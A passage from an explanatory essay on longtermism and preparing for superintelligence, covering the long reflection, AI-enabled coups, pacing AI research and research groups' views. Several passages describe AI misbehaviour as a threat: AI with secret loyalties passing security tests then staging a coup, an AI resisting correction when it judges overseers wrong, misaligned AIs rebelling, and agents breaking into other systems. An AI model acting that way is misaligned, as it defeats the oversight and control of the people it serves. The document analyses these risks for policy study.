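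Cotton-Barratt thinks people can make specific plans for perhaps twenty years ahead and can foresee almost nothing beyond a thousand. He would aim to reach good reflective governance somewhere in between, and he doesn't want anyone to commit to a version of it yet. Trying sooner could establish a flawed process that is just as stable as a good one, such as a thoughtful dictatorship that never discovers what is valuable. For now, he recommends encouraging truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity. He also mostly believes that good processes would reach similar moral conclusions. If they wouldn't, as MacAskill fears, the choice of process matters much more and is harder to postpone.

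| Proposal | Who decides | For how long | What prevents a premature choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Humanity, through open debate | Centuries to a million years | Nobody takes irreversible steps |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI that models what everyone alive would want | As long as the computation takes | The AI holds back where wishes conflict |
| Paretotopia | Existing powers, by agreement | No set period | Each party can refuse a deal that makes it worse off |
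| Good reflective governance | Left open | Indefinitely | Nobody commits to a version yet |
| Viatopia | Left open, though MacAskill wants power widely spread | Until people can steer well | People keep many futures possible |

*Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk* treats the long reflection, coherent extrapolated volition and good reflective governance as possible forms of one aim. But coherent extrapolated volition relies on the designers of the AI Yudkowsky proposed, and if they made a mistake, people might get no second chance. A society that keeps reflecting can correct its mistakes as long as it stays free to do so.

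### Would it take a world government?

Hanson's main objection to the long reflection is about enforcement. In the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. Its subjects might come to see a static world of debate as ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

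Such a government would have to prevent the changes that ordinary economic growth brings. Goldstein and Salib note that an economy growing at 3% a year would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years. Growth on that scale changes how people live.

Another problem is that the reflection is supposed to begin once humanity is safe, but making humanity safe may require the kind of choice people were supposed to reflect on first. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single nuclear power. According to the EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection*, critics see a general tradeoff between reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open.

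Some readers of the post on Hanson defended the idea. One pointed out that people lived with very little change for most of history, so a slow society needn't be unnatural. Another thought that only irreversible changes would have to wait, and that people could make many others as long as they kept seeking the truth. The reply was that whether a change is reversible depends on how much effort and loss we would accept to undo it, and that if we would accept enough, perhaps only extinction is irreversible.

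Part of the dispute is about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by emulated human brains. One reader thought that world would contain very little of what people care about. Hanson disagreed and said he would prefer it to an eternal reflection.

Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to consider especially important decisions. A temporary ban on claims to other star systems would qualify, since it wouldn't restrict growth on Earth. Somebody would still need the power to stop a launch, but that is much less power than they would need to control every lasting change. His objection therefore defeats a general halt but is compatible with a few narrow ones.

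### Would people agree to wait?

Even a narrow halt needs support. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the word "we" in discussions of viatopia, arguing that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, we would already have had it. The reader called hoping for a consensus "an intellectual utopianism in itself". Another doubted there would be enough public will to slow the race to superintelligence. In the forum discussion of Hanson, someone asked whether people would really pay for Alzheimer's research and then forbid everyone to live past 120 for thousands of years while philosophers deliberated.

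Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, gives a good reply to the worry about Alzheimer's research. Arel argues that most people want lives that are good enough, and that advanced AI could easily provide those. A society could speed up medicine and education and slow down only the uses of AI that might do permanent harm, so nobody would have to give up a cure while others debated the future of the galaxy.

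It doesn't help much with the race, because a contented majority can't by itself restrain a company or country that expects a decisive advantage from going first. Arel hopes that AI companies will be allies, and notes that several of their leaders signed a 2017 statement calling for great care in planning for advanced AI. But Arel acknowledges that competition may be pushing the companies away from the public interest, and that their statements may be for show.

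More time might not help. *The Long (Self-)Correction* criticises the long reflection for implying that people mainly lack time to think. If people can't safely oversee powerful AI or serve as its model, a pause helps only if it makes them better at correcting their own faults.

### Markets and democracy instead

Goldstein and Salib think our existing institutions, suitably updated, can find good futures without anyone describing them first. Prices reveal knowledge that people could never write down, such as how much of one thing they would give up for another. In theory, competitive markets reach outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Where markets fail, governments can break up monopolies, tax pollution and other harms to third parties, and transfer money to the poor. Elections then correct mistakes, because voters who see that things are going badly can remove whoever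 is in charge without knowing which policy is best.

Longtermists have been compared to Marx, who correctly saw dangers in early industrial capitalism but didn't foresee that elected governments would respond with the welfare state. MacAskill worries that people will avoid unwelcome moral truths. One reply is that people who retreat to the desert to protect their beliefs lose influence, while those who go out to persuade others risk being persuaded themselves. If open debate favours truth over ideas that are merely catchy, moral views should improve.

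The theory about markets concerns only efficiency, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. An outcome in which one person owns everything and everyone else is starving can be efficient. Avoiding it takes redistribution, and how much to redistribute is a moral question. Markets also respond to people who can pay, and elections to people who can vote. Farmed animals can do neither, and the same might be true of digital minds that companies own. Moorhouse and MacAskill fear that a rich and free society would never notice moral errors such as neglecting their interests.

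Elections would also need new rules. If every AI had a vote and people could create AIs cheaply, whoever bought the most computing power could win. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AIs that merely do what their owners want, or capping the share of votes that AIs can hold. Arel doubts that even an improved version of the present system could handle explosive growth, because growth would also strengthen the system's worst parts, such as addictive products and the pursuit of power.

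Goldstein and Salib say that liberal institutions could be the best choice even if they achieve only 10% of the possible value, as long as no others would do better. MacAskill could agree, since he also wants trade, widely shared power and limits on autocracy. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that their proposal may be one kind of viatopia. They and MacAskill disagree mostly about whether some decisions, such as who owns the stars, are too permanent to leave to institutions that work by correcting mistakes afterwards.

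### Is keeping options open a kind of lock-in?

A society that keeps its options open has to stop anyone from closing them. Doing that permanently might require some of the same methods as locking in particular values, as Finnveden and colleagues pointed out about democratic voting.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people can lock in a method without locking in a result. He gave the example of the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, whose delegates agreed on procedures that left room for free debate and later amendments. Giving one family absolute power would also have been a lasting choice, but it would have left far less room for change. A reader of Forethought's newsletter goes further and proposes that society treat every answer as provisional, even after billions of years.

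The distinction is real, but a method can still favour some results. A rule that every country must agree before anyone settles another star system favours those who want to leave space empty. MacAskill would also like new global institutions to expire unless people renew them, which would limit the damage from a badly chosen rule but give opponents of a good rule regular chances to end it.

The longer a society wants to keep its options open, the more protection it needs. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each decade that someone seizes permanent control. The society then has a 97% chance of keeping its options open for 30 years, 74% for 300 years, 37% for 1,000 years and about 1 in 23,000 for 10,000 years. A society that wanted to reflect for that long would therefore need institutions almost as hard to overthrow as the permanent regimes they are supposed to prevent.

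With superintelligent advisers, a short reflection might be enough. In its subtitle, Stefan Torges's *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026) warns that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". If people have to live with new ideas before they can judge them, reflection would take at least years, and perhaps generations, however fast the AI is.

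## What must be settled before superintelligence, and what do research groups recommend?

Superintelligent advisers could do more than shorten a period of reflection. They might solve almost every problem that stands between us and a good future, and then most work on those problems today would be a waste of effort. The argument for waiting goes like this:

1. A superintelligence will be either aligned or badly misaligned.
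2. If it is badly misaligned, it will take control, and no other preparation will matter.
3. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve the remaining problems, and it will do so far better than we could.
4. So only alignment needs work now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. Someone who spends years searching for new drugs by hand will gain little if AI soon does the same search in days. But in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that the third step often fails, because some problems will arrive before AI can help with them and some solutions are available only before then.

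### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these problems "grand challenges". A development qualifies if decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between extinction and the best outcome that perfectly motivated people could produce together. This is a much lower bar than existential catastrophe, and a technology that let a totalitarian regime seize 1% of all resources forever would meet it. The table shows how they sort the main challenges.

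| Grand challenge | Example | Arrives before superintelligent help | Chance to solve it closes early |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI disempowers humanity | Yes | |
| Destructive technology | Engineered pathogens or swarms of tiny drones | Yes | |
| Disrupted reasoning | AI argues persuasively for falsehoods | Yes | |
| Concentrated power | One leader commands an army of loyal robots | Yes | Yes |
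| Competitive pressure | Countries that neglect safety overtake the rest | | Yes |
| Value lock-in | Two governments sign a treaty that neither can ever leave | | Yes |
| Digital minds | Companies own beings that can suffer | | Yes |
| Space | One country takes the solar system's resources | | Yes |

They add two challenges that they don't sort, which are sharing the new wealth and coping with developments that nobody has imagined.

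Some dangers could arise without anyone intending harm. For example, if fusion plants produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, the heat alone would warm the planet by about 25°C. Some challenges are also opportunities. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

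A human power grab would probably come before an AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some. If the power grab succeeded, any later superintelligence would obey the people behind it, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. This problem is easy to miss in the argument for waiting, because the word "aligned" doesn't specify whose goals the AI serves.

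MacAskill and Moorhouse think we can mostly wait to prepare for atomically precise manufacturing and for technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably come late in the intelligence explosion. They would still like a few people to become experts in each.

### Agreements that work only beforehand

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, and one of them has a 20% chance of getting all the resources. It could instead accept a guaranteed 20% share. If the value of resources to a country grows with their square root, the guaranteed share is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45 and the gamble only an expected 0.2, so the country should take the deal. Once it has won the race, though, it has no reason to give up four-fifths of its winnings, because that would reduce their value from 1 to 0.45.

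Like Drexler's case for cooperation, the deal depends on diminishing returns. Each side must also believe that the winner will keep its promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard to arrange.

Other solutions take too long to put off. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and officials and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years. Precedents can also last. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

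Early work can also affect what help people get from superintelligence. For example, governments could change the rules that keep officials in sensitive jobs from using the best models.

This reply to the argument for waiting is strongest on the distribution of power, because a superintelligence's help would go to whoever held power. It is weaker on questions such as what digital minds deserve. A superintelligence might make more progress on those in a week than philosophers could in the next five years, so early research helps mainly if people would otherwise make lasting decisions before asking a superintelligence.

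### Preventing AI-enabled coups

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* lists many things people could do now. He expects many of them to "turn out to be misguided or even net-negative" on closer study. The first aim on his list is to prevent autocracy, because a dictator with a loyal AGI workforce could make almost any other mistake permanent.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which a small group, or even one person, could seize an established democracy:

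- A head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to them, and no longer needs human supporters.
- The leader of an AI project builds in a secret loyalty. Military robots pass every security test, then carry out a coup after the army has deployed them.
- Senior people in a company or government keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until they can stage a coup.

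Research groups recommend that companies audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their best models with several independent parties. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. MacAskill would also limit what senior executives can do with their own company's models.

Rules of this kind require someone to decide what an AI should do when its instructions conflict. Suppose the US president gives a military AI an order that may violate the Constitution. If the AI always obeys, it could carry out a coup, but if it refuses whenever it has doubts, it would have a veto over an elected government. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how confident the AI should be before it refuses, and leave the question open. Davidson has since collected hard cases like this because he thinks they may arise within ten years.

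In another Forethought piece, Stefan Torges points out that AI companies can't police how armies and intelligence agencies use their products, and that legislatures largely can't see this use. He therefore proposes laws on government AI, oversight by other branches, and separate model specs for government systems.

### Temporary rules and rules for space

MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to have expiry dates, which could come after 20 years, for example, or after computers have done a certain amount of work. Measuring by computer work matters because a society of fast digital minds might live through centuries of experience in one calendar year. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years.

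The best precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started renegotiating them after five years and brought the final agreements into force four years later. Countries outside the United States were more willing to join because the first terms weren't final.

MacAskill would apply the same approach to space. Governments could agree now on limits that take effect only once an intelligence explosion has started, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could also require international consent for any mission beyond the solar system. He thinks this clause might meet little resistance, because hardly anyone negotiating over the Moon expects to need it. But if governments accept the clause because they don't take it seriously, they may abandon it once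 they can reach the resources it covers.

### The values and rights of AIs

Most AI safety work aims either to make AI correctable, so that it lets people change it or switch it off, or to control it, so that it can't do serious damage even if it tries. MacAskill wants more work on a third approach, giving AI good values. If people stay in charge, they will rely on AI's advice, just as a president does, and presidents tend to govern better with principled advisers than with flatterers. If people lose control, how bad that is depends on the AI's values. An AI that cared a little about humanity might leave us a flourishing Earth and take the rest of the universe.

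Ideally, he would like AI to be unsure about ethics and to want whatever is best, as Alice does when she gives to charity. He argues that an AI with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning can correct its mistakes, while one with slightly wrong values will tend to keep them. He doubts that companies will build an AI that is unsure about ethics, because they want predictable products that avoid controversy. Such an AI might also be more dangerous, since it would have a reason to resist correction if it concluded that its overseers were mistaken.

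MacAskill and the philosopher Elliott Thornley also propose making AIs risk-averse. Suppose a misaligned AI values *x* units of resources at *x*/(*x* + 1). A guaranteed payment of 9 units is worth 0.9 to it, while a 50% chance of winning a whole galaxy by rebelling is worth less than 0.5. We could therefore pay it to cooperate, whereas an AI that valued every unit equally would prefer to rebel.

Paying AIs means letting them own things, which few laws now allow. MacAskill thinks most discussion of AI rights has been about consciousness and welfare, and that economic and political rights need attention too. Rights to property and wages might give AIs less reason to rebel, but granting these rights too early could help AIs gain power gradually. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend research before legislation. They do suggest some minimum standards, such as that any sentient AI should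 be able to state its interests truthfully and refuse a task for good reasons.

### A case for concentrated power

MacAskill's final suggestion, empowering responsible people, has the awkward implication that it helps for the same person to make all the decisions if the value of the future is the product of several factors. Suppose there are two crucial questions, and the future is worth 1 if both are answered correctly and 0 otherwise. If two people independently decide one question each, and each is right half the time, they succeed 25% of the time. A single ruler who gets both right 40% of the time and both wrong otherwise is less accurate on each question but succeeds more often.

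The multiplication used to show that great futures are rare also provides an argument for autocracy. MacAskill points this out himself, then gives reasons not to act on it. People who seek power for a good cause may be wrong about their own virtue, and they provoke opposition that a more cooperative plan would avoid. These reasons are sensible, but they come from outside the model, so anyone who relies on the multiplication should recognise this implication.

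### Slowing the explosion

A slower intelligence explosion would delay many of these decisions at once. If one country slows down, a rival may speed up and overtake it, but MacAskill is still somewhat hopeful that countries could cooperate. He argues that leaders already in power have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months and might cost them their position. Spies would also probably notice quickly if a rival broke an agreement to slow down, and the other country could then speed up too. This ability to retaliate makes cooperation easier to sustain than it would be in a single encounter.

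He suggests several ways to slow the explosion. A country with a long lead could use part of it to go more slowly. Governments could require safety tests for any AI that helps to develop AI. They could also limit how many power stations or chip factories anyone builds each year, which is easier to check than limits on software. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the explosion earlier, because faster progress in algorithms now would leave fewer easy improvements for AI to find later. That could lower the peak speed but would also leave less time to prepare.

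In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) proposes an "intelligence explosion convention". An expert panel would use technical benchmarks to judge when the explosion had begun. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for one month and convene other nations to draft treaties on the challenges to come. MacAskill wants the threshold set early enough to prevent a catastrophe but late enough for AI to help with the negotiations.

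AI may be close to the threshold that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested in 2025, which is the automation of half the labour of machine-learning researchers. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The two measures may not match, but Anthropic's figure suggests that governments would have to choose the panel and the benchmarks very soon.

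A month is also very short, given that Intelsat's members took four years to settle the final terms for one satellite network. The convention would probably work only if diplomats had drafted most of the treaties beforehand and AI helped with the rest.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill also compares a joint international project with one run by the United States alone. He says the international project would be more legitimate, would constrain each member's power, and might gain a longer lead by pooling resources. Its main disadvantage is bureaucracy, which could cause it to fall behind. He wants international projects to limit only the most dangerous AI abilities, particularly the ability to do AI research, and to promote helpful ones such as forecasting. He isn't sure it is technically possible to separate the two.

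Other proposals go further or give the decision to different people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence too soon, whereas MacAskill's convention would mainly prepare governments for its arrival. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity set the pace of frontier AI, independently of companies and governments. That would address the complaint that a few people are deciding for everyone, but governments would still have to enforce the assembly's decisions.

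### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Support for slowing down grew in 2026. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, several technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for pacing.

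Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, assumes the safety case for pacing holds and asks how pacing would affect American security. Pacing here means running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He concludes that the US could probably do this without unacceptable risk to its security, because its lead of a few months in research matters less than its advantage of about nine to one over China in computing power.

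Part of the advantage is faster research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart would do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. The American company could match its rival's speed with about 29% of its own computing power (1 ÷ 3.5) and use much of the rest for safety and security.

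The other part is the number of AI workers. If China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9, and China spends half of its unit on research, it has 0.5 left to deploy AI. The United States could match that research and have 8.5 units left, which is 17 times as much. If three American companies each had to match China's research, the United States would have 7.5 units left, or 15 times as much as China.

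The exact US advantage over China in computing power is uncertain, but the argument doesn't depend on it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put it at roughly ten to one. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang put it at about seven to one, and the US lead in models at six to nine months. At seven to one, the United States would still have 13 times as much computing power left for deployment as China.

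Parrack adds that pacing may not slow companies much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give companies time to secure their models, because a rival that steals a model can erase its developer's lead overnight.

He sees the greatest danger in two things going wrong together, such as a slowdown while export controls on chips fail. China could also pool its computing power when American companies can't. If the American total were split evenly among four companies, each would have only 2.25 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project.

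In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's essay on pacing, Bauschard (2026) questions what a US lead over China is for, asking how a small advantage in models would become military domination and how China would react if it did. Parrack finds it reassuring that the United States could field nine times as many AI workers as China, since that lead would make it safer to slow down. But the same lead could also make it easier to seize power. MacAskill warns against letting any one country dominate, because even a democracy could turn autocratic once it no longer needs human labour.

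### What the research groups conclude

A handful of organisations have produced most of the work on these questions.

| Group | Active | Main conclusion or focus |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005–2024 | Reduce existential risk first |
| 80,000 Hours | since 2011 | Use your career to help the transition to AGI go well |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | since 2013, first under another name | Prevent astronomical suffering, especially from conflict between AIs |
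| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 2018–2025 | No single position; published cases for and against strong longtermism |
| AI Futures Project | known for *AI 2027*, published in 2025 | Expect superintelligence soon and prepare for loss of control |
| Forethought | since 2025 in its present form | Prepare for many challenges, and improve the future as well as protecting it |

The research groups agree that advanced AI could be among the most important events in history and that society isn't ready for it. None thinks we should leave alignment until later. They differ most about what comes after alignment. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, assumed for years that a civilisation would probably do well enough if it survived. Forethought's main researchers think it would probably miss most of what was possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries more about futures worse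 than extinction.

Research groups also disagree about concentrating power. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the United States slows down and solves alignment, and a small committee ends up in control of superintelligence. *AI 2027* doesn't present this ending as a recommendation, but many people who fear an AI takeover would consider it a success, because a single careful project has no rivals to rush it. MacAskill concludes that a single project looks worse once we consider how good the future would be. He concludes the same about plans to restrict helpful AI for fear that AIs will conspire. This disagreement affects policy today, since a government can't both merge the leading companies and keep them independent.

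Some researchers and groups have changed their minds. In 2020 MacAskill doubted that ours was the most influential time, but by 2025 he was leading a group devoted to the next few years. 80,000 Hours used to recommend a wide range of causes, then announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI. It's less clear that Bostrom's 2026 models of an early launch of superintelligence reflect a change of mind, since he doesn't endorse the moral view behind them.

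### How much weight do these conclusions deserve?

Agreement between the groups is weaker evidence than it appears, because many people have worked in several of them. MacAskill, Greaves, Mogensen, Trammell and Thorstad all worked at the Global Priorities Institute, and Bostrom, Ord, Drexler, Sandberg and Cotton-Barratt worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. MacAskill also cofounded 80,000 Hours and has sat on its board, so its interviews with him don't count as independent scrutiny.

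They have shared funders too. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky cofounded, made large grants to both Oxford institutes and to 80,000 Hours. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy before joining Forethought, according to *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a forum post by an admirer of Forethought who hopes to work there. These ties don't show that the arguments are wrong, but people who find such arguments unconvincing rarely spend their careers on them, so mistaken assumptions may persist for a long time.

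The groups criticise one another's work. Mogensen and Thorstad wrote some of the best objections to longtermist arguments while at an institute founded by longtermists. More distant critics, such as Hanson, have mostly responded in blog posts. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls the series' central argument "surprisingly robust" but says the series speculates too much about how the future would go.

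Outside support has grown for one part of the argument, that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, Stan reported in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic were urging governments to act. That month, Aguirre's *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations to rein in the race to superintelligence, but said practical solutions were needed. These people have reached similar views on the speed and danger of AI progress from different starting points. They haven't endorsed the claim that a surviving civilisation would waste most of its potential, or any particular plan for other star systems.

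### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

People who are unsure when AGI will arrive often plan for the earliest plausible dates because they think their work would matter most then. Fewer people would have had time to prepare, so each would make a bigger difference. Today's companies and leaders would also still be in charge, which makes it easier to see whom to influence. The AI Futures Project's forecast in *Why America Wins* puts the crucial period in 2027 and 2028, which would leave very little time for slow projects.

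MacAskill has questioned whether short timelines offer more leverage. When time is short, every contribution is scarcer, but many of the most useful ones become impossible. It takes time to train researchers and negotiate treaties, and a young field needs years to find out which of its ideas are bad. With more time, people could also learn from weaker AI and get its help.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that AGI arrives within three years and a 75% chance that it arrives later. A quick project does 3 units of good if AGI comes soon and 1 if it comes later. A slow project does nothing if AGI comes soon and 3 units of good if it comes later.

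- Quick project: 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5.
- Slow project: 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.25.

The quick project has three times as much effect if AGI comes soon, but the slow one is still the better choice. They would be equally good if the chance of early AGI were 40%, and the quick project would be better if the chance were higher. So a modest change in the forecast can change a donor's best choice, even if their view of what makes a future good stays the same.
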